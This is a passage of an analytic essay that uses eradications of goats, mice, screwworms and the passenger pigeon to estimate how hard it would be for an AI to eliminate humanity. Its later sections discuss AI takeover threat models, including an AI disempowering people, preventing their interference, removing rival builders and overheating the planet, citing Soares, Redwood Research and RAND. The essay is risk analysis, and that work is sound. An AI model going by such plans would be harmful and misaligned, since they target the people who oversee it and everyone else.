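The model exaggerates how steeply costs rise. It predicts that reducing Santiago's goats from 79,579 to 1,000 would take 4.4 sweeps and clearing the rest another 9.9, so removing the last 1,000 should have taken 69% of the effort. It took about a third of the money. One reason is that searching is not the main expense when goats are everywhere, because shooting them takes time however easy they are to find. Some hunters shot more than 80 in a day. The other reason is that the team stopped searching at random and used Judas goats to find the others.

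### Wary animals, breeding and new arrivals

The figures of 9.9 and 26 sweeps depend on every target being equally easy to find. Suppose instead that ten of the 1,000 goats are wary, and that a sweep is only a tenth as effective against them. The expected number of survivors becomes

$$990\,e^{-c} + 10\,e^{-0.1c}.$$

After 9.9 sweeps almost four goats are still alive, nearly all of them wary, and a 95% chance of clearing the island now takes 53 sweeps in total. If 1% of 8.2 billion targets were equally hard to find, the number of sweeps needed would rise from 26 to 212. That number depends far more on how hard the wariest targets are to find than on the size of the population. Making the wary goats twice as hard to find doubles the number of sweeps, while doubling the number of goats adds less than one sweep for ordinary goats and about seven for wary ones. No number of sweeps is enough if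 some targets live where the search never goes, as an isolated human community might.

Real populations contain such minorities, and eradication campaigns create more of them. Carrion and colleagues write that goats quickly became wary of helicopters and hid in bushes, caves and lava tunnels, so pilots had to drop off hunters to go in after them. The teams made it their priority to let no goat escape an encounter, because one that got away would be harder to kill the next time.

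An independent review for the RSPB thought mice most likely survived the eradication attempt on Gough because other animals ate the bait, leaving the mice too little for too short a time. It also gave a moderate to high probability that some survivors of the first round preferred natural food, of which there was now more for each mouse. *Factors Contributing to Recent House Mouse Eradication Failures on Islands* (Springer, Wolfaardt and colleagues, 2024) describes a workshop that compared Gough with Midway Atoll in the Pacific, where another attempt to eradicate mice failed in 2023. The islands have little in common except that mice on both had learned to eat seabirds. Participants found support for both explanations and could not settle on one. If the survivors preferred natural food, another round of the same bait would have achieved little. Some survivors may also tolerate the poison better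 than other mice, in which case their descendants will be harder to kill.

Breeding adds a minimum speed. If the population grows at a rate $r$ per year and hunters complete $s$ sweeps per year, the expected number after $t$ years is

$$N(t) = N_0\, e^{(r-s)t},$$

which falls only if $s$ is greater than $r$. A population that doubles every year has $r = 0.69$, so hunters who remove half of it each year will be doing so forever. At one sweep per year, getting 1,000 such animals down to the level that took 9.9 sweeps without breeding would take 32 years and 32 sweeps. At ten sweeps per year it would take about 13 months and fewer than 11 sweeps. Working faster therefore reduces the total work as well as the time, which is a good reason to raise all the money before starting. For a species that grows by 3% a year, the minimum is so low that breeding hardly matters unless the campaign drags on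 for decades.

New arrivals are worse, because they keep the expected population above zero. If $i$ animals arrive each year, it settles at $i/(s-r)$. In the Galápagos, people bring the goats by boat. Carrion and colleagues count at least twelve deliberate introductions since 1990, about one every 20 months. Fishermen wanted a supply of meat, and some people used goats against the park in a dispute over fishing permits. In 2004 a protester held up a sign threatening to put goats on Fernandina, the one large island that had never had introduced herbivores. Six goats turned up on Santiago in 2009, three years after the park had declared it clear, and monitoring and removing them cost $32,393. The park responded by trying to clear the whole archipelago, so that nobody would have a nearby herd to take goats from.

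Carrion and colleagues conclude that goat eradication is no longer limited by an island's size, but by money, bureaucracy and public consent. Their results partly support this. The three islands that still had goats in 2011 were all inhabited, and eradication on southern Isabela was unfinished because of a town, not because of the area's size. But their claim is about goats, which are large, sociable and visible from the air. Gough was the largest island where anyone had tried to eradicate only mice, and that attempt failed.

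### What a more intelligent hunter would gain

It helps to write out the time that a search takes:

$$T = \frac{A\,(\ln N + 2.97)}{n\,w\,v},$$

where $n$ is the number of search teams, $v$ is their speed, and $w$ is the width of the strip in which a team finds and kills everything as it passes. Better detection increases $w$. Better knowledge of where the animals live reduces $A$, because hunters can skip ground that never holds any. Planning reduces the term in brackets. Hunters who never covered the same ground twice and never missed an animal would need one sweep instead of 9.9 for 1,000 goats, or instead of 26 for 8.2 billion targets. So a perfect search plan saves a factor of ten or so in the first case and 26 in the second, which is a lot, but it still leaves a full sweep of the area to do.

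Knowing exactly where each target is would save much more. If 1,000 goats were scattered at random over Santiago, a team clearing a strip 100 metres wide would travel about 58,000 km to sweep the island 9.9 times. The shortest route through $N$ random points in an area $A$ is roughly $0.71\sqrt{NA}$, which here is about 550 km, so perfect information would cut the travel by a factor of about a hundred. Judas goats supplied a little of this information, and a more capable agent could presumably find better sources of it. Somebody would still have to visit every goat, including those in lava tunnels.

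Better knowledge made the second attempt to clear rats from Palmyra, a Pacific atoll, succeed, but the work was still heavy. Hindustan Times' *Rats ruled Palmyra Atoll for 70 years* reports that the first attempt, in 2001 and 2002, failed partly because rats lived in the crowns of coconut palms while most of the bait fell to the ground. Knowing this, planners of the second attempt had bait placed in the crowns, and a year later the rats were gone. The work took 41 people 28 days in June 2011 and used 38,561 kg of bait on 235 hectares, or about 164 kg per hectare, compared with about 31 kg per hectare on Gough.

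Gough is a harder case because its planners had prepared so thoroughly. They had tested whether mice living in caves would find the bait, whether it would stay on cliffs, and whether other animals would eat it, and found that hardly any did. *A lesson for planning rodent eradications* (Samaniego 2022) reports that staff searching the lowlands two weeks after the first round unexpectedly found no bait. After the second round, 85% of the bait disappeared in five nights. Invasive slugs appeared to be mainly responsible, and nobody had ever reported them interfering with an eradication by air. A more intelligent planner might have thought to check for slugs. But once the team was on the island, even a planner who understood the problem in July could not have got another shipload of bait in August. The team had only what the ship had brought, including a reserve of 23%, and helicopters could spread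 it only in light winds, with little rain and high cloud.

Nobody has been able to work out by reasoning alone why the eradication on Gough failed. Springer and colleagues note that eradication projects tend to plan for success and save money on monitoring, so when one fails there is little evidence to explain it. This is the shortage of data that Amodei describes, and fixing it on Gough means sending people into the north of the island to catch mice. The next large attempt to eradicate mice, a $25 million project covering about 30,000 hectares of Marion Island, will begin with a trial on 975 hectares in April and May 2027.

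New Zealand is preparing to remove pigs, mice and cats from the 46,000 hectares of Auckland Island over eight years. The rangers know a good deal about how cats behave and have trail cameras to watch them. In *What it takes to find a feral cat on Auckland Island* (Clements, 2026), a ranger describes spending three days installing a grid of these cameras, much of it crawling through scrub on hands and knees.

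## The screwworm: an eradication that got easier as numbers fell

The government released flies that sought out the last screwworms in the United States, so people didn't have to search for them. The New World screwworm, *Cochliomyia hominivorax*, is a fly about the size of a housefly that lays its eggs in the wounds of warm-blooded animals, including people. Most maggots eat dead tissue, but screwworm maggots eat living flesh, and a severe infestation can kill an untreated animal within one to two weeks. *The Fall and Rise of Screwworm* (Potter, 2026) cites a 1935 government survey that found more than 1.2 million infestations and 180,000 dead livestock in Texas alone. Ranchers hired workers just to inspect animals and treat their wounds.

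### Knipling's idea

Edward Knipling, an entomologist at the US Department of Agriculture (USDA), wanted to stop the flies from laying viable eggs. He knew that a male screwworm mates with many females but a female mates only once, so a female whose one mate is sterile leaves no offspring. He also knew that the flies were sparse, which meant that a factory could produce more of them than lived in the wild. The Agricultural Research Service's *The Life and Vision of Edward F. Knipling*, a memoir by his son, puts their winter density in the southernmost United States at perhaps 25 to 50 per square mile.

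Baumhover's *A Personal Account of Screwworm Eradication* dates Knipling's idea to 1937. Knipling had no way to sterilize the flies until 1950, when a colleague read that the geneticist Hermann Muller had sterilized fruit flies with X-rays without changing how they mated. According to Klassen and Curtis's *History of the Sterile Insect Technique* (2005), two others had the same idea independently in the 1930s and 1940s, one in Moscow and one at a tsetse fly station in what is now Tanzania.

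The technique works as follows:

1. A factory raises larvae by the million on artificial food.
2. Staff expose the pupae to gamma rays, which damage the chromosomes in the males' sperm.
3. Aircraft release the adult flies over infested land.
4. Wild females that mate with sterile males lay eggs as usual, but the embryos die.
5. The programme keeps releasing flies, generation after generation, while inspectors treat wounds and restrict the movement of livestock.

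### Four generations on paper

Knipling described the effect with a simple equation, which Long (2019), in *Sterile Insect Technique for the Elimination of Screwworm Flies*, writes in this form:

$$F_{t+1} = \lambda F_t \cdot \frac{F_t}{F_t + S}.$$

$F_t$ is the number of wild females in generation $t$, assumed to equal the number of wild males. $S$ is the number of sterile males released each generation, and $\lambda$ is how many daughters of a female with a fertile mate survive to breed. The fraction is the chance that a female's mate is fertile.

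Take a stable population ($\lambda = 1$) of 1,000,000 females, and release 2,000,000 sterile males in each generation.

| Generation | Wild females | Sterile males per wild male | Females with a fertile mate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000,000 | 2 | 33% |
| 1 | 333,333 | 6 | 14% |
| 2 | 47,619 | 42 | 2.3% |
| 3 | 1,107 | 1,806 | 0.06% |
| 4 | 0.6 | | |

The first release cuts the population by two-thirds, and the fourth, with the same number of flies, cuts it by 99.9%. A random search removes the same share of the remaining animals in each sweep, so it would need seven and a half sweeps to get from 1,107 animals to 0.6. Sterile males do it in one generation because a smaller wild population has fewer mothers, and each is less likely to meet a fertile male. Once sterile males greatly outnumber wild ones, the next generation is roughly $F_t^2/S$, so a population a tenth the size leaves a hundredth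 as many daughters.

The number of sterile males released for each female removed still rises, from three in the first generation to about 1,800 in the last. But the sterile males find the last 1,107 females by instinct, so people don't have to do the searching that took the goat hunters so much effort.

### What the model assumes

The example assumes that the wild population would otherwise stay the same size. If it can grow, it shrinks only when

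$$S > (\lambda - 1)F_t.$$

Suppose each female with a fertile mate leaves five daughters that survive to breed. Releasing 2,000,000 sterile males against 1,000,000 females would then fail, because the next generation would have about 1,670,000 females. A worked table in *Historical applications of induced sterilisation in field populations of mosquitoes* implies the same fivefold growth. It starts with 1,000,000 fertile males, and with 9,000,000 sterile males released per generation, the population falls to 500,000, 131,580, 9,535, 50 and then zero. The releases total 45 million sterile males, compared with 8 million in the stable case.

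Growth also creates a tipping point. With fivefold growth, 2,000,000 sterile males per generation will eliminate a population of 400,000 females but cannot stop one of 600,000 from growing. It therefore helps to start releases when numbers are already low, such as after a cold winter, and to treat wounds so that fewer larvae survive.

The model also assumes that sterile males mate as successfully as wild ones, that the two mix evenly, and that no fertile flies arrive from outside. None of these assumptions is quite true, so programmes release far more than two sterile males for each wild one. The United Nations' Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) calls for a ratio of at least 10 to 1 throughout the infested area.

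Factory males may also become worse at mating in the wild, because flies bred in a factory for many generations adapt to it. Bull and Gomulkiewicz (2022), in *The sterile insect technique is protected from evolution of mate discrimination*, report that this weakened the screwworm programme in the 1970s, until managers replaced the factory stock with wild flies.

A worse problem would be wild females that learned, or evolved, to avoid sterile males, much as some goats learned to hide from helicopters. Bull and Gomulkiewicz simulated a population in which a few females strongly preferred wild males. When these females started at 0.9% of the population, they multiplied at first, but the population still died out because the wild males they preferred were disappearing. When they started at 3%, the population survived, although a release only 5% larger would have eliminated it. Wary goats become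 a bigger obstacle as the herd shrinks, but choosy flies depend on the rest of the population for mates.

This protection depends on keeping releases constant. If a programme saved money by cutting releases in step with the wild population, the ratio of sterile to wild males would stay fixed. The decline would no longer accelerate, and choosy females could survive.

### From Curaçao to Panama

Knipling and his colleagues first eradicated the fly on Curaçao, a Caribbean island of about 170 square miles (440 square kilometres), where they worked out how many sterile flies they needed and how to spread them. Bushland, Lindquist and Knipling announced the method to other scientists in *Eradication of screw-worms through release of sterilized males* (1955). A campaign in Florida followed in 1957, helped by an unusually cold winter that had killed many of the flies. Baumhover thought that after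 a mild winter it might have taken three years.

Texas began its campaign in 1962. It was not declared free of the screwworm until 1982, according to the Congressional Research Service's *New World Screwworm* (2026). News reports often give 1966 as the year the United States eradicated the screwworm, but that year's declaration left out Texas. The country had 95,000 cases in 1972, according to The Daily Beast's *Flesh-Eating Parasite Cases Triple in Terrifying Surge*. Eradication in the United States did not last while flies could still come in from Mexico.

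The programme therefore moved south. Mexico was free of screwworm by 1991, and Nicaragua reported its last case in 1997. *An Overview of the Components of AW-IPM Campaigns* reports weekly releases ranging from 24 million flies over Belize to about 120 million over Nicaragua. Nobody has tried to make the species extinct, and the campaign stopped in eastern Panama, where the land is narrow and a permanent barrier of sterile flies could keep out wild ones from South America.

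From 2012, the USDA spent about $20 million a year on the barrier, which paid for 20 million flies a week and the field work. *Morphological and Molecular Characterizations of Cochliomyia hominivorax* cites an estimate that eradication saved $1.3 billion a year from the southern United States to Panama and parts of the Caribbean. That is 65 times the annual cost of the barrier, though this comparison leaves out the decades of spending needed to achieve eradication.

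Of the campaigns so far, this is the strongest example of knowledge replacing material. Treating animals' wounds had not eradicated the fly, and spraying a continent with insecticide would have killed many other animals. Knowing that females mate only once made it possible to eradicate the fly by releasing sterile flies, which harm no other species. The campaign still needed factories, aircraft and a permanent supply of sterile flies.

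### The barrier fails

In 2022 officials found 621 cases in the barrier zone, the most since Panama declared eradication in 2006. In early 2023 the fly broke through. The Congressional Research Service reports that no government or international body has publicly explained why. The number of cattle in the zone had doubled to 133,000 since 2006, and the USDA also pointed to poor wound care and worse supplies for the factory. Some researchers suspect that the factory strain had weakened again. Twenty million sterile flies a week may also have been too few once there were so many more animals to infest, which is how a population would pass the tipping point in Knipling's model. There isn't enough evidence to tell these explanations apart.

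Panama declared an emergency in July 2023. The fly spread through Costa Rica, Nicaragua, Honduras and Guatemala, and reached southern Mexico in November 2024. On 3 June 2026 the USDA confirmed the first US case of the outbreak, in a calf in Texas.

Reuters' *How the US was left exposed to the flesh-eating screwworm* (2026) describes how slowly the supply of flies grew. In April 2023 the commission that runs the barrier decided to raise production from 20 million flies a week to 100 million. The increase took 19 months, or about 27 screwworm generations. A Panamanian official said that by then the authorities knew 100 million was not enough. A second factory opened in Mexico in June 2026, three to four months late because of a change of government. Reuters puts the combined output at about 150 million a week, while Texas Public Radio's *New World screwworm spreads across Southwest* (2026)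 says 200 million. Both figures are far below the 500 million a week that Reuters gives for the 1960s campaign and that experts recommend now.

KEDT's *Screwworm cases surpass 190 in U.S. as November infestations surge* (2026) reported that the USDA had confirmed 191 infested animals in Texas, New Mexico and Arizona by 29 November 2026, 104 of them in November. Very few cases occurred in August and September, but an entomologist told Texas Public Radio that the summer had been too hot and dry for the fly, so the lull is weak evidence of whether the releases were working. Mexico had recorded about 51,000 cases by early November. Even so, the USDA has been reopening the border to Mexican cattle, and USDA (2026) lists Nogales, Arizona, as the fourth port to reopen, on 30 November.

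There are too few sterile flies for every affected area, so the USDA sends all of them to northern Mexico and the United States, and none to Chiapas, the Mexican state with the most cases. Some experts told Reuters that pushing the screwworm back to Panama could take a decade.

### What more knowledge could still do

The people responding to the outbreak already know how to eradicate screwworms. Between fiscal year 2024 and May 2026, the USDA committed about $1 billion in emergency money, including $726 million for building a factory in Texas and $5.6 million for research at its Agricultural Research Service. The agency first estimated that the factory could take up to five years to build. Giving the project top priority cut the estimate to about 18 months, and another $250 million brought the opening forward by six months, to April 2027. The USDA says the factory will produce up to 100 million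 flies a week at first and 300 million a week by late 2028.

Better knowledge can still increase each factory's useful output. Current factories raise both sexes, although only the males reduce the wild population. The USDA says a new male-only strain will double the supply of useful flies. That would not by itself close the gap between 150 million and 500 million, and somebody would still have to release the flies every week.

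Knowledge would have helped most before the barrier failed. When screwworms turned up in deer in the Florida Keys in 2016, the government eradicated them within months for about $3.2 million. An agent that understood what the rise in cases in Panama meant in 2022 might have expanded production of sterile flies then, while the screwworm population was still small enough for a modest release to work.

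### Generation time

Sterile males prevent the next generation of flies rather than killing the existing one, which dies of old age or other causes. This is quick for screwworms because a generation takes about three weeks in warm weather, so the four generations in the example would take about 12 weeks.

Knipling's equation gives five generations for a population of 8.2 billion people, with the same ratio of two sterile males to each fertile one. A human generation is over 25 years, so that would take more than 125 years. It would also require 8.2 billion sterile men, and each woman could have only one partner. The method makes no sense for people, but any method that works only by preventing births would be slow. Even if all births stopped tomorrow, some of today's infants would still be alive in 90 years.

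Greater intelligence would not shorten that wait. Amodei's point that the outside world moves at its own speed applies especially strictly here, because the human lifespan sets the length of the wait. People would also notice within a year that births had stopped, and would have decades to find out why and respond. An agent could safely wait only if it could prevent them from responding for all that time, in which case it would already have disempowered them by some means other than sterility.

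Gene drives would need far less material, but they face the same limit. A gene normally has a 50% chance of passing from a parent to each offspring, and a gene drive raises that chance. Researchers have proposed drives that produce mostly males or make females less fertile, which would shrink a population over several generations. The insects would make the copies, so there would be much less need for a factory. In August 2026 the Congressional Research Service described gene drives for screwworm as experimental and said that the USDA had not deployed any in its eradication programme. They still need regulatory review, and some need further scientific testing. Scientists are studying similar drives for malaria mosquitoes, invasive rodents and crop pests.

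The fastest possible spread is easy to calculate. Let $q_t$ be the share of gene copies in the population that carry the drive. If mating is random, carriers pass the drive to all their offspring, and it does them no harm, then

$$1 - q_t = (1 - q_0)^{2^t}.$$

A drive that starts in one gene copy out of 1,000 passes 50% after ten generations and 99% after 13. Thirteen generations is about nine months for screwworms and more than 300 years for people. A drive that reduces fertility would spread more slowly, because its carriers leave fewer offspring, and no drive can reach a group that does not interbreed with the rest.

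## The passenger pigeon: extinction that nobody planned

People killed off the passenger pigeon, *Ectopistes migratorius*, without intending to. Most of them wanted meat to eat or sell, and the sellers lost a business when the birds ran out. In the early nineteenth century it may have been the most numerous bird in the world. By about 1900 none were left in the wild, and the last captive bird, Martha, died at the Cincinnati Zoo on 1 September 1914.

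Blockstein and Tordoff's *Gone forever* puts the population at three to five billion, about a quarter of all land birds in North America. The figure is rough, because nobody seriously studied the species while it was alive. The pigeons ate acorns, beechnuts and chestnuts, which ripen in huge crops in different places each year, so the flocks wandered the eastern forests looking for them. In spring the whole population gathered in probably fewer than a dozen groups. The largest nesting on record, in Wisconsin in 1871, covered 850 square miles (2,200 square kilometres). According to Yeoman's *Why the Passenger Pigeon Went Extinct* (2014), a naturalist later estimated that it held 136 million breeding adults.

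Nesting in such numbers protected the birds, because local predators could eat only a tiny share of them. But it also meant that anyone who found one colony had found a large part of the species.

### The telegraph and the railway

Pigeon hunters learned by telegraph where the birds were nesting and went there by train, whereas goat hunters in the Galápagos spent much of their money on finding goats. The United States had 23 miles of railway in 1830 and more than 30,000 by the Civil War. At the peak of the trade, about 1,000 professional hunters worked the colonies, and the railways took their barrels of birds to the cities. After 1861 only a handful of colonies were too far from a railway or a port to exploit. In 1881 hunters even used wagons to empty a colony in Oklahoma that was 110 miles from the nearest line.

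Railways carried 1.5 million dead pigeons out of Petoskey, Michigan, in three months of 1878, and boats may have taken as many again. Blockstein and Tordoff think up to 10 million birds died at that nesting. A conservative estimate put the whole nesting population that year at 50 million. The railways and the telegraph had been built for other purposes, so the hunters paid almost nothing for the most expensive part of a search.

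Blockstein and Tordoff doubt that killing adults could have wiped out the species. A net could take more than 100 birds at once, but the rest of the colony went on nesting. People did more damage by taking nearly all the nestlings and by shooting inside the colonies, which made the adults abandon their nests. This went on for about 20 years, twice a pigeon's lifetime, so whole generations died without replacing themselves, much as screwworms do when they mate with sterile males.

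Stanton (2014), in *Present-day risk assessment would have predicted the extinction of the passenger pigeon*, tested the possible causes with 6,000 versions of a population model covering 1800 to 1900. The versions differed in hunting, forest loss, how often nesting failed and how fast the birds could breed. In 467 of them the population fell to 1,000 females in at least one run, which Stanton treats as extinction in practice. All 467 included commercial hunting, with a maximum catch of more than 4 million birds a year.

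Forest clearance mattered less than one might expect, because half the forest could still support a very large number of pigeons. Discover Wildlife's *It once numbered in the millions and even blocked out the sun* calls clearance the main cause and says about half of the country's native forest had gone by 1872. In Stanton's reconstruction, the breeding habitat shrank by 52.8% over the century. Across all 6,000 versions, this loss had the most influence on how low the population fell. But among the 467 versions that came close to extinction, it had only 1.2% of the influence on the outcome, compared with 34.6% for the size of the catch and 25.0% for failed nesting.

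### Why the last flocks did not recover

The pigeons' decline seems to have accelerated as they became scarce, although critics of the hunting explanation have pointed out that scarcity should have reduced hunting for profit. Suppose there were 300 million pigeons in 1871 (Blockstein and Tordoff say "hundreds of millions") and 50 million in 1878. If the population had kept falling at that rate, about 23% a year, the last bird would have died in the 1940s. To disappear by 1900, the population had to fall by an average of 55% a year after 1878. The starting figures are guesses, but starting from 500 million would only move the extinction date to the 1930s.

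Blockstein and Tordoff's explanation is that small colonies could no longer swamp their predators. Suppose the predators around a colony can destroy $K$ nests in a season. A colony of $n$ nests then loses a share $K/n$ of them. If $K$ is 10,000, a colony of a million nests loses 1% and a colony of 10,000 loses everything. Each pair laid a single egg, so if a fraction $m$ of the adults dies each year, the colony can keep up its numbers only when

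$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left(1-\frac{K}{n}\right) \ge m, \qquad\text{that is,}\qquad n \ge \frac{K}{1-2m}.$$

With $m = 0.3$, the colony needs at least 25,000 nests to avoid shrinking, even if every chick that leaves the nest survives to breed. I chose these values only to show the mechanism, and nobody measured the real ones. Below some minimum size, a colony shrinks even without hunters.

Other biologists have suggested that the pigeons needed a large colony to breed at all. Blockstein and Tordoff disagree, because a few pairs nested alone even when the species was abundant, some bred in captivity, and many of the last birds collected were young. Stanton had no data to model either effect, so her model probably understates how quickly the last flocks would have disappeared.

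Geneticists have disagreed about whether passenger pigeons had often been scarce before people arrived. *Drastic population fluctuations explain the rapid extinction of the passenger pigeon* (2014) argues that the species' numbers had always swung widely, which left it vulnerable when people arrived during a downswing. According to Scientific American's *3 Billion to Zero*, the team used DNA from three museum birds to estimate an average breeding population of about 330,000 over the past million years, with lows of 50,000. Murray, Soares and colleagues (2017), in *Natural selection shaped the rise and fall of passenger pigeon genomic diversity*, compared mitochondrial DNA from 41 birds and found that the population had been stable for the last 20,000 years. They also examined four full genomes and concluded that natural selection, which works more efficiently in a very large population, had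 removed much of the species' genetic variety. The earlier team had taken this low variety as a sign of small numbers.

The later work is based on more birds and explains why the earlier method would give wrong results. It also fits the predator explanation, since Murray and colleagues suggest that the pigeons had evolved traits that helped them in enormous flocks but became a handicap in small ones.

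People kept shooting passenger pigeons "until the very end", the researcher Joel Greenberg told Yeoman. The last known attempt to form a colony, in Wisconsin in 1887, broke up after two weeks, probably because of gunfire. In 1900 a boy in Ohio shot one of the last known wild birds without knowing what it was. But the species died out without anyone having to find every bird or pay to remove the last ones. Removing the last 1,000 goats from Santiago, by contrast, cost $2.0 million. In 1910 and 1911 the American Ornithologists' Union sponsored rewards for evidence that any wild pigeons survived, but nobody collected a reward.

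### Elimination as a by-product

An agent that changes the environment for its own purposes does not have to spend effort finding survivors, because the change reaches them wherever they live. The passenger pigeon is only a partial example, since people also killed the birds on purpose, and clearing the forests alone would probably not have caused the extinction.

According to *Distribution Patterns of Grasshoppers and Their Kin over the Eurasian Steppes*, farmers who ploughed up dry steppe often severely reduced or eliminated local populations of the Moroccan locust. By the end of the twentieth century, an expert thought new outbreaks in the North Caucasus and Crimea extremely unlikely, but serious ones followed after 2011. The Rocky Mountain locust, a devastating pest on the North American prairies, died out within 30 years. *Insights into the neutral and adaptive processes shaping the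 spatial distribution* still calls its extinction inexplicable.

Unplanned extinctions are common. *Undiscovered bird extinctions obscure the true magnitude of human-driven extinction waves* estimates that at least 1,300 to 1,500 bird species, about 12% of the total, have died out since the Late Pleistocene. People probably intended very few of these extinctions. The other 88% of species are still here, though, so a species that lives alongside a more powerful one has usually survived so far.

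Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, expects people to fare worse than the pigeons. In *But why would the AI kill us?* he argues that a superintelligence indifferent to people would still destroy them, because it could use the energy in living things. He says, from memory, that burning a square metre of the biosphere yields about ten times as much energy as the same area receives from a day's sunlight. This is about right, since land plants hold some 450 billion tonnes of carbon, or roughly 7 kg of dry matter per square metre of ice-free land, and burning that would release about eight days' worth of sunlight.

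Eight days of sunlight is a small gain, and human bodies contain only about 0.01% as much carbon as the plants. Soares answers that the AI could take both the energy in the biosphere and the energy of the Sun, as long as each was worth more than the resources needed to collect it. If the AI surrounded the Sun with collectors, the Earth would freeze even if the AI had no use for anything on it.

He adds that people who had built one superintelligence might build another, so the AI would have a reason to remove them as potential rivals. This is a motive for attacking people, so the AI would again have to put effort into finding them. But it applies mainly to people with chips and power stations. A fishing village cut off from both would be no threat for a long time, and disempowering everyone else would remove the remaining threat.

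*Wouldn't AI takeover leave survivors?*, an article on the volunteer-supported AI risk website AISafety.info, discusses that village. Participants in a forecasting tournament had argued that killing nearly everyone is incredibly difficult, and that an AI might not bother with remote communities. The article responds that the AI's industry would still affect those communities. Blast radius limits a bomb and immunity limits a disease, but an industry can keep growing until it runs short of matter and energy. It might cover the land with factories, heat or cool the planet, or take it apart for materials. The argument assumes that the AI already has uncontested control of the world and cares about nothing that requires living people.

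### What it would cost to leave people alone

One reply is that ants do well alongside human industry. People have little use for most anthills, and a much more capable AI might likewise want resources that have little to do with human life. Leaving things as they are is also often easier than replacing them.

This is a fair point about motive, but it leaves out a reason ants survive. People need breathable air, plants and moderate temperatures, and ants can live with all of these. People therefore protect the ants' living conditions when they protect their own. Machines could work in air that nobody could breathe, so an AI would not protect people by accident in the same way.

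It might still protect them on purpose, if doing so took few enough resources. Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* estimates that preserving the Earth would probably take less than a billionth of an AI's resources. That is plausible for sunlight at least, because the Earth intercepts slightly less than half a billionth of the Sun's output. An AI that enclosed the Sun could leave a gap for the Earth and lose only about that fraction of the energy.

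An AI in a hurry might not give up even that much. Redwood Research points out that a very slight concern for people would not save them if waiting a month meant losing much more than a millionth of what the AI wanted. The figure of a billionth also applies only if the AI has the whole solar system or more to draw on. While its industry is confined to the Earth, the Earth is nearly everything it has, and sparing the planet could mean giving up most of its growth.

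Soares thinks that making an AI care about people even slightly is almost as hard as aligning it fully. But a commenter replying to *But why would the AI kill us?* put the chance that an AI takeover would involve billions of deaths at only about 50%. The examples of the pigeons and ants can't settle this disagreement, because it is about what an AI would want.

### How much industry it takes to overheat the Earth

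Waste heat is the easiest of these side effects to put numbers on. Nearly all the energy that an industry uses ends up as heat, and the Earth can lose heat only by radiating it into space. It now radiates about 240 watts per square metre, at an average surface temperature of 288 kelvin (15°C). Radiation rises with the fourth power of temperature, so if the atmosphere stays the same, each degree of warming adds about

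$$\frac{4 \times 240}{288} \approx 3.3\ \text{watts per square metre}.$$

Warming the Earth by 10°C through heat alone therefore takes about 33 watts per square metre, or 1.7 × 10¹⁶ watts over the planet's 5.1 × 10¹⁴ square metres. People now use about 2 × 10¹³ watts, so the industry would need roughly 840 times as much, which is just under ten doublings. Reaching that level would take just under 300 years if energy use grew by 2.3% a year, or about tenfold per century, and about ten years if it doubled every year.

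The calculation leaves out climate feedbacks, such as the extra water vapour that warm air holds, which traps more heat. Climate scientists' central estimate is that doubling carbon dioxide adds about 3.9 watts per square metre and eventually warms the Earth by 3°C. If that ratio held up to 10°C, 13 watts per square metre would be enough to produce 10°C of warming. This reduces the growth required by a little over one doubling, or about 40 years at 2.3% a year. The oceans delay the warming, because they take years to warm at the surface and centuries at depth. A few years' delay hardly matters over three centuries but would noticeably lengthen a ten-year schedule.

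The source of the energy matters more. Solar panels on the ground mostly capture sunlight that would have warmed the Earth anyway, so the calculation applies to fuels, nuclear reactors and power beamed from space. To get the same 1.7 × 10¹⁶ watts from panels that are 20% efficient, an industry would have to cover about nine-tenths of the planet, including the oceans, and people would lose their land and food instead of overheating.

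Ten degrees of warming might not kill everyone, since some cold places would become milder. But if the industry kept growing, then after fewer than three more doublings it would give off as much heat as the Earth absorbs from the Sun. By the same formula, the warming would then exceed 50°C. An AI would have reason to stop earlier because its machines need cooling too, and it could move the hottest work into space.

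Greater intelligence might shorten each doubling, but it would not change how much heat it takes to warm the planet. How fast an AI-run industry could grow depends on whether machines can build and maintain more machines without people. People would still be alive for most of the construction. Three doublings before the 10°C mark, waste heat would have warmed the Earth by only about 1.3°C, but the industry would already be about 100 times the size of today's. An agent taking this route could ignore where people live, but it would have to keep them from interfering during construction.

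## RAND's study of three routes to human extinction

Waste heat would make the Earth uninhabitable only after an AI had built an industry hundreds of times larger than today's. Researchers at RAND, an American think tank best known for its work on nuclear strategy, studied what an AI could do with threats that people already worry about: nuclear war, disease and climate change. Michael Vermeer, Emily Lathrop and Alvin Moon published the study, *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, in May 2025. They expected to find that none of these threats could cause human extinction, but concluded that climate change could.

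### The hypothesis and the method

Vermeer, a physical scientist, describes the project in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* He worked with an engineer and a mathematician, and they hypothesized that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, because people are too adaptable, plentiful and dispersed. The goat hunts suggest that dispersal is a much bigger obstacle than numbers.

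The team used scenario analysis: for each threat, they set out what an actor would have to do, estimated the physical effect, and compared it with what extinction would take. They reasoned from known quantities and did not run an experiment, although The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* calls the scenarios simulations. They defined extinction as the death of every person, which excludes the collapse of civilization. They also asked only whether an AI could succeed, not whether it would try.

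*Extinction of the human species*, a scholarly review, gives slightly different conditions for extinction. A catastrophe would have to eliminate virtually everyone in every environment where people live, and leave the survivors unable to support themselves or reproduce. People would also have to fail to learn about the threat and respond in time.

A hypothesis like RAND's is easier to refute than to confirm. One sound scenario is enough to refute it, but if three analysts find none, they may have missed one.

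### Nuclear weapons

Nine countries hold more than 12,000 nuclear warheads between them. The RAND team supposed that an AI could somehow launch them all and concluded that the explosions, fallout and nuclear winter would most likely leave survivors.

The explosions alone would not kill everyone because people are too spread out. Twelve thousand warheads come to one for every 680,000 people, or one for every 10,800 square kilometres of ice-free land. If each destroyed everything across 100 square kilometres, an overestimate for most modern warheads, together they would cover 1.2 million square kilometres, less than 1% of that land. They would kill far more than 1% of people, because so many live in cities, but killing the rest would take a separate warhead for each remaining village.

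Fallout reaches further, but the team found that there are too few warheads to irradiate all the usable farmland. Soot reaches furthest, blocking sunlight and ruining harvests wherever people live, so nobody has to aim it at the survivors. The team argued that there would be too little of it, calculating that even if the AI chose the places with the most to burn, the fires would produce less ash than the meteor that wiped out the dinosaurs. Published estimates put the soot from a full-scale war between the United States and Russia at up to about 150 million tonnes, and the soot from the meteor impact at around 15 billion tonnes.

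That gap does not guarantee survivors, because nobody knows how much soot it would take to starve everyone. The best-known projection is that 150 million tonnes of soot would cause a famine that kills more than five billion people within two years and leaves about three billion alive.

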